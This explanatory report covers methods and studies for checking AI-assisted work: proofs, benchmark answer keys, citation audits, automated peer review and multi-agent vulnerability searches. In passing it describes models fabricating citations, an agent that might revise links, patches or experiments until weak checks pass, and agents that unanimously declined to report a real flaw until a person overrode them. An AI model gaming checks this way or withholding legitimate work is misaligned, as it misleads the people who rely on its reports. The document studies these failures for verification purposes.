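Code outside a proof can fail even when the proof is sound. The blog kirancodes examines a compression program whose author had proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GB returns the original. A Claude agent did more than 105 million test runs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, supporting software that the program needs but the proof did not cover. The theorem also does not guarantee any compression, since two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it.

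Sometimes a proof concerns a simplified model instead of the program. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, first proved a property of a model of its balance checks. It later proved that the C++ function was equivalent to the model. Without the second proof, the first would have shown only that the design was sound.

A proof that the old and new versions of the log-search program always give the same output would have to define "valid log file". A definition that allowed only one time zone would make the proof easier but exclude the files most likely to expose a mistake in reusing dates. The reviewer should read the definition before accepting the claim that the output never changes.

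### Finding errors by attempting a proof

Trying to write a proof can reveal a bug even if the proof is never finished. Category Labs found a flaw in its balance checks this way before anyone had written the code. According to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026), the company's engineers saw leading models miss bugs in ordinary review but find them when asked to write proofs.

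The results of a controlled test were less clear. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic tried four methods on 21 known bugs. In one method, Claude Mythos 5 wrote informal arguments that the code was correct, and in another it reviewed the code as an agent. A bug counted as found only if the model supplied an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently.

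| Information given to the model | Informal proofs | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 8 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Code and the rule it should follow | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

Knowing the rule mattered far more than which of these two methods was used, which matches the earlier experiments on writing tests from a specification. The other two methods did much worse, and neither found any bugs without the rule. With it, fuzzing with a model's help found one bug, and symbolic execution, which analyses many possible inputs at once, confirmed two. Several recent models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code, so the scores may partly reflect memory. The informal arguments also did not have to satisfy a proof checker, which might have exposed more gaps.

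### When the reference solution is wrong

A re-derivation can differ from the official answer because the official answer is wrong. GPT-6-Astra, the best agent in TheoPhysEval, solved 49 of the 50 problems when it had web access, at an average cost of under $3 each. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every case, the corrected solution matched the model's. The experts were working in their own specialties, on problems that would typically take them a day or less.

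Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They asked physicists to audit six sets of physics problems, three of them based on publicly available exercises. In those three sets, the physicists examined 152 cases originally graded as model errors. They attributed 148 (97%) to faulty questions, reference solutions or graders, and four to the model. The researchers had selected questions that GPT-5.6-Sol appeared to get wrong on every attempt, so the 97% rate does not apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

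Correcting the materials can change how capable a model appears. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after corrections. Part of the increase came from removing 86 of the 202 questions, so the two scores cover different sets of questions.

Both investigations looked mainly for errors that had counted against a model. If a model and an expert make the same mistake, the model's answer is marked correct, so nobody has a reason to check it. Seeing the model's answer may also bias an expert towards it when revising a solution. For one benchmark, CritPt, Ansari and colleagues did not have the official solutions, so their auditors derived the answers independently.

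When an answer and its reference disagree, a reviewer can use the same approach and ask someone who has seen neither to solve the problem from its premises. Doing this for a random sample of the answers that agree with their references would also uncover some of the mistakes that the two share.

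## Checking links, references and quotations

Reviewers often have to check a claim against the source it cites. AI systems write references that look right but lead to the wrong page or name a work that does not exist. Even a real source may not support the sentence that cites it.

### Five checks on a reference

Suppose a report says that a 2019 trial enrolled 400 patients, and it quotes and links to the trial's published results. The reviewer can make five checks, starting with the easiest.

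| Check | In this example | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The link opens. | The address leads to a page. | Usually a program |
| The work exists. | A database or library holds the trial results. | A program, if a database covers the field |
| The details match. | The authors, title and date belong to that work. | A program, with a person for near matches |
| The passage is there. | The quoted line appears in the text. | A program, if it can open the full text |
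| The passage supports the sentence. | The line gives 400 as the number of patients enrolled. | A reader |

A working link does not prove that the cited page exists, because some websites redirect visitors to the publisher's home page when a page is missing. Mismatched details can also be an innocent error. Times Higher Education's *Broken citation or academic misconduct* explains that reference managers, the programs researchers use to store citations, sometimes import the wrong details for a real article.

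A program can search for a quotation word for word. It should ignore differences in spacing, quotation marks and hyphens at line ends, or it will flag genuine quotations. The reviewer still has to read the surrounding text, because even an exact match can mislead. For example, the words "the drug is safe" appear in the sentence "We cannot conclude that the drug is safe". A reviewer's own quotations need the same check, which "Reviewing research papers by running code and tracing claims" covers.

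The hardest check to automate is whether a passage supports the sentence that cites it. A report might claim that a trial enrolled 400 patients, citing a passage which states that the researchers screened 400 patients and enrolled 312. A search for "400 patients" would succeed, although the passage contradicts the report. A language model can judge whether the passage supports the claim, but that judgement can also be wrong.

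### Dead links and invented links

A link can fail because the page has disappeared or because it never existed. The Wayback Machine, an online archive, keeps dated copies of web pages. If it has a copy, the page existed, and the reviewer can check the passage against it.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answers to 100 research questions. It classified a failed link as *stale* if the archive had a copy and *hallucinated* if it had none. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% were hallucinated. The table shows five of the ten systems.

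| System | Failed | No archived copy | Archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Most of OpenAI Deep Research's failed links had once worked, which suggests it found real pages through an outdated search index. For GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models with search, none of the roughly 110 failed links had an archived copy. Those models may have made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results.

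Deep research agents search in many steps and write long reports. The two in the study had a combined hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. This difference is weak evidence about such agents in general, because Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the simpler systems.

A page with no archived copy may still have existed, because the archive lacks many real pages. Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but counting these real pages as invented would make the rates too high.

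It is also hard to check links automatically when websites block automated visitors. When the researchers used a real browser to revisit 600 links that their program could not classify, 11% were dead. The rest led to a working page or to a site that was running but restricted access, for example with a paywall. In a second test, the result depended heavily on how the researchers counted links to Reddit, which limits automated visits. GPT-5.1 cited 15,273 Reddit pages. The researchers opened some by hand and then counted them all as working, so 8.5% of the model's links failed. Counting them all as dead would have raised the figure to 26.7%.

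Models can also check links as they write. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool, urlhealth, that tests a link and looks for an archived copy. The share of broken links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links the models proposed.

The experiment measured only whether the links worked. A model that keeps replacing a link until one opens may end up citing a page that does not support its claim, much as a coding agent can revise a patch until it passes weak tests.

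### Working links that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. A program paired each sentence with the pages it cited and tested whether each page opened. A language model then judged separately whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the specific facts. People reviewed between 50 and 100 of these judgements to calibrate the judge.

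| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked and led to a relevant page, but fewer than half supported the facts in the sentence they were attached to. Someone who opened each link and glanced at the page would therefore have approved many citations that a careful reader would reject.

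An unsupported sentence is not necessarily false. The judge gave no credit if the page contradicted the sentence, left out the fact or was unclear. Some scoring rules may have made support look rarer than it was. A link at the end of a passage counted as the source for every earlier sentence that had no link of its own, even if the model had cited it only for the last one. If a sentence drew on two pages, the judge scored each page separately, so both could fail even if together they supported the sentence.

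The sample may also be smaller than it appears. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 research questions, but the models' success rates at producing a cited report include 83.3% and 96.7%. No whole number of successes out of 130 gives either rate, which is the kind of inconsistency the GRIM test detects. All 14 rates are possible with 30 questions, so each model's scores may be based on about that many.

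Searching more did not improve the citations. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were relevant. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts when they have to combine many sources. Longer searches may also lead models to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

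The gap between a source's relevance to a claim and its support for that claim is not new. According to Rao and colleagues, a 2023 audit of four AI search engines found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. They also describe a test of a checking system on 6,350 citations that misrepresented their sources. The system was almost perfect when it could open the source, but only 66% to 80% accurate when the source was behind a paywall.

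### Two audits of published papers

Two large audits in 2026 looked for references to works that do not exist, and they defined a fabricated reference in different ways.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A program searched for each title in two databases of academic work and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed non-academic sources and corrected titles the program had misread, which left 1.54% without a match. The researchers looked for those in Google Scholar.

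Even before language models were widely used, some references had no match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier unmatched rate as ordinary error and counted only the later increase as hallucinated, rather than judging references one by one. By August 2025, this excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimated that the four archives would gain 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

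This method shows roughly how common the problem is but not which references are false. It also depends on ordinary errors staying at about their earlier rate. The link to AI is plausible because papers whose wording suggested more use of language models also had more of these references. Peer review removed few of them. Among bioRxiv papers later published in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still in the journal version.

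The other audit, published in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, classified individual references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The system looked up the identifier given with the reference and compared that record with the citation.
2. If the two differed, it applied filters to remove harmless differences.
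3. It searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
4. If no database contained the work, the reference counted as fabricated. If the work existed but the identifier was wrong, it counted as a reference error.

The system flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references, in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

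According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of the total. This probably left out many fabricated references, because a work that does not exist has no identifier of its own. The audit could check such a reference only if it carried another work's identifier.

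The effect of this choice may be large. For late 2025, the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013% of references at about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central a few months earlier was about 20 times higher. The *Lancet* figure is better seen as a count of likely fabrications than as an estimate of the total.

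Both audits also leave out references to real works that do not support the claim they are cited for. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations the "bigger and more important problem" in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Onweller and colleagues' results suggest the same for AI-written reports, where citations that did not support the claim were far more common than broken links.

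### False alarms among millions of references

A search for such rare errors needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. Suppose a program wrongly flags 0.1% of sound references. Almost all of the 97.1 million references in the *Lancet* audit were sound, so the program would produce about

97,100,000 × 0.001 = 97,100 false flags.

That is 24 times the number of references the audit flagged. Even if all 4,046 of those were fabricated and the program found every one, only about 4% of its flags would be right. The program could still be useful to someone reviewing a single paper. With 40 references per paper, it would raise a false alarm in about one sound paper in 25.

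In an interview with 林 (2026) for *AI催生生物医学科研危机* ("AI sets off a crisis in biomedical research"), Topaz called false alarms the project's hardest technical problem. His team combined several automatic filters, including a language model, with checks by independent human reviewers. CIDRAP reports that the system's *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, was 91%. This implies about 364 false flags, or one for every 270,000 references checked.

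Measuring what the system missed would be much harder. People can estimate precision by checking a sample of the flagged references, but finding missed cases means searching the references that the system passed. If one in 10,000 of those were fabricated, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the audit did not estimate recall, the share of fabricated references that the system caught. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the audit also left out considerable detail about its methods.

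The same team later audited papers in physics, chemistry, engineering and computing. According to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), the system flagged 1,135 of 21.6 million references. Two experts reviewed 400 flags and confirmed 85.8%. About one in seven was therefore wrong, even with careful filtering, so an editor should search for the cited work before accusing an author of inventing it.

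Asking a language model whether a reference looks real can be unreliable. The Decoder reports that in tests with CiteAudit, a tool and benchmark for checking references, commercial models such as GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations. At that rate, a model would wrongly flag almost 20 references in a list of 40 legitimate ones.

### When the detector is wrong

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (İlter, 2026) corrects an error in its first version. That version reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced, and treated this as evidence of widespread fabrication. When İlter re-examined the 939 citations flagged as untraceable, none was fabricated.

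Much of the error came from extracting references from PDF files. The program looked for DOIs, the permanent identifiers of academic works, but often included text that followed them, so the lookup failed even though the work existed. The program also found no references in 16 of the 50 papers.

For the new audit, İlter used the source files for the PDFs and searched four services. İlter no longer treated a failed lookup as evidence that a work did not exist, but searched again for the unresolved references and judged them by hand. Of 9,012 checkable references, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. The first version of the audit had caught none of the 13, and nine were in papers from which it had extracted no references.

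Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeras, which combine the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of the nine had the real work's correct identifier, so a link built from it would have opened normally. A link check would miss these two, although Rao and colleagues expected it to catch every kind of fabricated citation. Automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine, so a reviewer should compare the whole reference with the work itself.

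Finding a title in a database doesn't prove that the work exists either. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) describes an article that never existed but had more than 500 citations in Web of Science, a large citation index. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of invented works in Google Scholar, which lists them because other papers cite them. Their method accepted a reference if several papers had cited a work with the same title, so it could have missed an invented reference that many authors had copied.

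### What a sound reference proves

A reference that passes all five checks proves that the source supports the sentence, but the source can still be wrong. For example, if an author accurately copies one of the inconsistent p-values that statcheck finds, the reference is sound but the claim may be false.

The reviewer should find out where the source got its information. A news article about a clinical trial may repeat a number from a press release, which may give the planned number of patients instead of the number enrolled. Ten articles that copied the figure from the same press release add no more evidence than one. The original report is usually the best place to check, along with any later correction or retraction.

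A model may also answer from memory and then cite a document that seems to match. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which up to 57% of citations were added this way. The document may well support the answer, but a search for a matching source can miss evidence against the claim. A reviewer who reads only the cited works would miss that evidence too, and needs to run a separate search.

A fabricated reference does not show that the claim is false. Topaz told CBS News in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that a reader who discovers such a citation cannot tell whether the stated fact is accurate. The reviewer can report that the claim has no support and look for a real source.

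A fabricated reference matters more when the paper's conclusions depend on the claim it supports. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but in one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references that the system checked were fabricated. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough when the false references are incidental, but that journals should retract papers whose conclusions depend on them.

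## Reviewing research papers by running code and tracing claims

A research paper can contain references, derivations, computed results and judgements about what they mean, so reviewing one may require all the checks described so far. Reviewers with limited time can again start with the claims that the main conclusion depends on.

Tracing these dependencies also shows which derivations to redo. Suppose a paper proves that an algorithm always finishes within a certain number of steps, and its appendix contains 12 intermediate results. If the main proof uses only four of them, errors in the other eight cannot affect it. Among those four, a result that is new or relies on an unusual assumption is worth checking before one from a standard textbook.

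### How FactReview works

Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, describe a system that combines these checks. It dates from April 2026, and the October version ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It works in five steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** A model lists the statements that someone could verify separately. The system confirms that the passage behind each claim appears in the paper, and it marks the claims that support the main contribution as core. It also checks the writing, figures and references.
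2. **Compare them with the literature.** The system looks for related work that the authors did not cite and tests whether their contribution is new. It also checks whether cited papers support the sentences that cite them.
3. **Examine the derivations.** It works through those in the main text, looking for skipped steps and unstated assumptions.
4. **Inspect the code and the experiments.** It checks whether the code matches the described method and whether the comparisons are fair.
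5. **Run the code.** For claims that only a run can settle, it plans an experiment and notes the value the authors reported. A person approves the plans and their cost, and core claims go first.

A run counts as evidence only if it uses the same data, measure and model as the claim. If the code fails, the system has up to three rounds to fix things like software versions and file paths, but it may not change the experiment. Without that restriction, it could keep adjusting the experiment until it got the reported number.

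Each claim then receives one of four labels. "Supported" means the evidence is sufficient, and "Unverified" means it is too thin to decide. A claim with a problem is "Questioned" if the authors might be able to explain it and "Flawed" if no reasonable explanation would resolve it. A model judges each piece of evidence, but an ordinary program chooses the label using fixed rules. The system does not recommend accepting or rejecting the paper.

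### Results on 300 papers

Yue and colleagues tested the system on 300 papers, mostly in machine learning. Annotators had labelled the claims, and the table shows how often each system agreed with their labels.

| System | Problem claims marked "Supported" | Problem claims detected | Sound claims marked "Supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 29.6% | 43.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Code | 16.8% | 68.9% | 80.4% |
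| Codex | 15.3% | 70.6% | 81.7% |
| FactReview | 6.8% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

Codex is the most informative comparison because it used the same model, instructions and budget as FactReview. Excluding claims the annotators could not verify, about one in eight of the claims Codex marked "Supported" had a problem, compared with one in 16 for FactReview. However, FactReview confirmed slightly fewer sound claims.

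The annotators started from claims that FactReview's own extraction step had proposed, although they added and removed some. This may have favoured FactReview. But FactReview also detected 74.6% of the problems that human reviewers had raised publicly, compared with 68.3% for Codex.

Comparing claims with the literature contributed most to finding problems, and detection fell by 14.6 percentage points without it. The share of problem claims marked "Supported" rose from 6.8% to 12.4% when the labels came from a model given the same evidence and written rules, rather than from the fixed rules themselves. This supports the advice from the patch-review experiments to let a simple program act on decisive evidence.

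In another test, ten graduate students reviewed 36 papers. They found an average of 5.6 known problems per paper in 95.6 minutes on their own, 7.1 in 33.7 minutes with a Codex report, and 9.4 in 24.8 minutes with a FactReview report. The times with a report include reading it but not producing it.

### When code is missing or does not run

Only 28 of the 300 papers had released code, and most of those did not yield a usable result.

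| Stage reached | Papers |
|---|---|
| The authors released code. | 28 |
| The data were available and the software could be set up. | 19 |
| At least one experiment finished. | 14 |
| The system could extract the relevant result. | 11 |
| The result matched the conditions of the claim. | 8 |

Repairs raised the number of experiments giving valid results from 24 to 36, of the 56 the system had planned, with most of the gain in the first round. Model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper across the whole set. For papers with a completed experiment, the total including computing time was $14.40.

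If the code is missing, a reviewer can still check the references, derivations and experimental design. Claims that can only be tested by running the code remain unverified, but this is not evidence against them. FactReview records what was missing so that the reviewer can ask the authors for it.

For the 28 papers with code, removing the execution step raised the share of problem claims marked "Supported" from 6.5% to 8.0%. The step had produced usable evidence for only eight papers, so this small effect does not show that running code is unimportant.

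### What running the code shows

One of the papers described a system that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. The authors credited most of the improvement in quality to a language model specialised in urban scenes. But a reviewer could see from their own results, without running any code, that a texture step had a larger effect on FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones. Removing the texture step worsened FID by 15.38, while removing the language model worsened it by 4.49.

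The authors also claimed that the instructions controlled how the scene looked. FactReview read the code and found that the program chose its rendering prompts from a fixed set of descriptions. It then ran the program on the same objects with two instructions, "university campus" and "industrial district". The program passed identical descriptions to the renderer both times, which is strong evidence against the claim.

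A third check was inconclusive. Two runs gave FID values of 392.46 and 390.18, worse than the reported 368.72, and FactReview could not explain the gap. It labelled the claim "Questioned", which is reasonable because the cause could as easily be an undocumented setting as an error by the authors.

Even if a reviewer reproduces a paper's result exactly, the paper's conclusion can still be wrong. Suppose researchers compare students who chose to use a tutoring app with students who did not, and report that the app raised test scores by 6 points. A reviewer runs their code and also gets 6. This confirms that the number follows from the data and the code, but the students who chose the app may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

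| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the reported number follow from the data and code? | Run the code again. |
| Does the code carry out the described method? | Compare the code with the paper. |
| Does the result depend on chance? | Repeat the run with different random seeds. |
| Are the data accurate? | Trace a sample back to the original records. |
| Does the comparison answer the question? | Examine the design of the study. |

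The reviewer should also check that the code computes the result instead of printing a stored number. Changing some of the input data should usually change the output.

In FactReview, examining the design separately reduced the share of problem claims marked "Supported" from 12.7% to 6.8% across all 300 papers.

### Expert ratings of 2,960 criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) is a much larger study of human judgement. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

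The AI reviewers worked from the manuscripts as they stood before review. They could open supplementary files, run code and search the web, except for the publisher's sites. Each could raise up to five criticisms per paper and had to support them with quotations.

The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it had any significance, they judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

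| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Top marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. Only GPT-5.2 clearly beat the best human reviewer on the combined measure.

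The format may have helped the AI reviewers. With a limit of five criticisms, they had to leave out minor points, whereas human reviewers averaged 8.8 criticisms each. The required quotations may also have raised the AI reviewers' evidence scores. The AI reviewers did best on significance, which was the hardest quality to judge. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance 59.9% of the time and on its correctness 85.8% of the time.

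The AI reviewers also tended to repeat one another. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism with every criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from different AI reviewers, compared with about 3% of pairs from different humans. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviewers raised fewer points, and shorter lists produce a higher match rate. For example, two reviewers who raise the same five points match in 5 of 25 pairs (20%), while two who raise the same ten points match in 10 of 100 (10%). Even so, another human reviewer raised only about a quarter of a given human's points, while the AI reviewers' lists must have overlapped heavily. Agreement among several AI reviewers is therefore only weak evidence that a criticism is right.

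Still, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human had raised, and 81.8% of those were correct. The three AI reviewers could not replace the human panel, though. Together, they criticised 83.0% of the parts of a paper that the humans had criticised, but made only 46.3% of the humans' points.

### Recurring weaknesses and discoveries in code

Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses into 16 types. The most common, with 54 of 260 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that outsiders could not reproduce a particle physics result from the published details. The expert agreed that details were missing but considered the objection irrelevant, because researchers at CERN normally keep such details internal.

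Another 46 comments described excessive demands, and 37 described criticisms that something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality study had not corrected a known bias, although the manuscript contained an equation for doing so. A further 28 comments said that AI reviewers repeated each other, and 24 said that reviews were vague or wordy.

In 28 comments, the scientists also praised the AI reviewers for reading code. In a physics paper about neural networks that model electrons, GPT-5.2 noticed that the main formula was ambiguous and that the code allowed two versions of the calculation, so readers could not tell which one the authors had used. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this, and the expert explained that reading code takes too long to do regularly.

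In another case, an AI reviewer suspected that a program for simulating molecules would fail if its training examples became too similar. It ran a small test with such examples, and the calculation stopped with an error. This showed that the method could fail, but not that any of the reported simulations had.

Newer results are mixed. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) reported that AI reviews were better "by every measure we could construct", even compared with unusually good reviews by well-paid experts. For *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (October 2026), Hamroun had four current models review 200 articles from leading journals. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of reviews, with individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models detected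 between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

Published articles can still deserve major revision, so the harsh verdicts are not necessarily wrong. But if a model recommends major revision every time, its recommendation gives an editor no information. The planted flaws test more directly whether a reviewer finds errors, and they show that an impressive review can miss a serious one.

### Checking criticisms against the manuscript

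When a reviewer wrongly claims that something is missing from a paper, anyone can check the error. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) developed an automatic check for such errors and applied it to human reviews from NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference.

The model Grok 4.5 splits each review into separate claims, then looks for evidence in the paper. To refute a criticism, it must quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper, and a program checks whether the quotation appears there. If it does not, the criticism no longer counts as refuted. In one case, a reviewer complained that the paper did not mention a study by de Haan and colleagues, and the model quoted a sentence from the paper that discussed it.

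The check refuted 18.2% of the 5,527 concrete criticisms (those that the paper itself could settle) and upheld 34.1%. It could uphold a criticism only if the criticism was that something was missing, and only after searching for it under at least three terms. A correct complaint about a faulty proof step would usually remain undecided, so these percentages do not show how often reviewers were right.

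The refutation rate may also be too high, because Liu and colleagues had only the final versions of the papers. Authors may have added missing material in response to the reviews, and 89.1% of the refuted criticisms assumed that something was missing.

A confirmed quotation may also fail to answer the criticism. The checker was right in 48 of 50 test cases with known answers, but these cases were simple. Each supposedly missing statement came either directly from the paper or from an unrelated one.

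Criticisms that a second, independent committee also raised were refuted about as often as the others, so agreement between human reviewers did not make a criticism more reliable by this measure. *Peerify* (2026) describes a similar method that retrieves relevant passages from the manuscript and labels each claim in a review as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined.

Reviewers can apply the quotation rule to their own reports. Before complaining that a paper omits something, they should search the paper for it under several names and quote any passage that comes close.

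### Scores that depend on wording

Authors can raise their papers' AI review scores without improving the research. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a model reword papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, without changing the science. The average AI score rose by 0.45 points. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that superficial rewording also raised AI scores in other disciplines, including scores for scientific soundness.

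Clearer writing may deserve a higher presentation score, but it doesn't make an experiment sounder. Asking several AI reviewers may not solve the problem, because they may share the same biases. Baumann and colleagues found that AI scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores.

Human scores also predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did. This is weaker evidence, because the decisions drew on the human reviews and can be wrong.

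Rewording a paper does not change what its code computes, but it could still affect a system such as FactReview, because a model reads the paper and selects which claims to test.

### Verification before scoring

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, argue that AI should produce evidence for human reviewers instead of imitating their comments or predicting their scores. Their January 2026 paper supports this with a simple model. Reviewers verify a share *q* of papers and score those by their true value. They score the rest by impression, which adds random error. If *r* is the variance of that error divided by the variance of true value, You and colleagues give

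correlation between score and true value = 1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*).

Deriving this again from their assumptions gives a different result. The squared term is correct if every paper's score blends evidence and impression. If reviewers verify some papers and judge the others by impression, the term should be (1 − *q*), without the square. With *r* = 1 and half the papers verified, the correlation is then 0.82 instead of 0.89. The main conclusion holds, because more verification still makes scores follow true value more closely.

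The model also includes authors, who divide their effort between doing sound work and making it look good. As reviewers verify less, authors gain more from appearance, and eventually an author who cares only about scores has no reason to work on soundness. Real researchers also care about being right and about their reputations, so the model is more a warning about incentives than a forecast.

You and colleagues propose several kinds of evidence that AI could produce:

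- a map linking each main claim to its support
- quick tests for common faults in code and data
- repeated runs to show how much a result varies by chance
- tests under changed conditions, to see whether the result still holds

If a paper reports a 0.5% improvement in image recognition, an AI reviewer would repeat the experiment with different random seeds instead of commenting on the paper's novelty. Conferences could first check whether a paper's main claims are backed by code, data or proofs, and give detailed reviews only to papers that pass. They could also audit a random sample of accepted papers, which would make weak results riskier to submit.

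You and colleagues consider three opposing views. One is that human scores are the best available guide, because nobody knows a paper's true value at the time of review. They reply that these scores come from overworked reviewers, so a system trained to match them would copy the reviewers' blind spots. Imitation would also make it easier to write papers that appeal to those reviewers.

Another view is that bias and inconsistency are bigger problems than a lack of verification. You et al. expect decisive evidence to reduce both. This is plausible for disputes about a result's correctness, but less so for disputes about its importance.

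Some people want to keep AI out of peer review because of confidentiality, hidden bias and the risk of reviews that only look thorough. You et al. accept these risks but argue that human reviewers cannot keep up with the growing number of papers. They call a collapse mathematically inevitable unless verification capacity grows, but that follows only if submissions keep growing and human capacity stays fixed. AI may also add capacity more slowly than they hope, since FactReview obtained usable results for only 8 of the 28 papers that came with code.

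## Why review that cannot be checked has limits

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month in which one person directed AI agents to look for flaws in widely used software. More than 80 agents took part in the first search of OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt data. They reported that an attacker could decrypt messages by sending altered copies and watching how the software responded. Ten agents, including one based on a stronger model, reviewed the report, and all agreed that the flaw was real. Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The attack required certain responses to differ, but they were identical, so an attacker would have learned nothing from them.

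OpenSSL checks the format of part of a message and extracts a key from it. All ten reviewers assumed that a message with a valid format always yields the real key, but only the original message does. An altered message that happens to pass the format check yields a wrong key, which fails the next check, so the result looks the same as for a message with an invalid format. More reviewers with the same assumption would have repeated the mistake.

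Agents also unanimously decided not to report a real flaw in lcms2, a library that converts colours between devices, because an attacker seemed to need an impractically large file of 174 MB. Agarwal overrode them. An agent assigned to look for smaller files found that 4.8 KB was enough, and the flaw now has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

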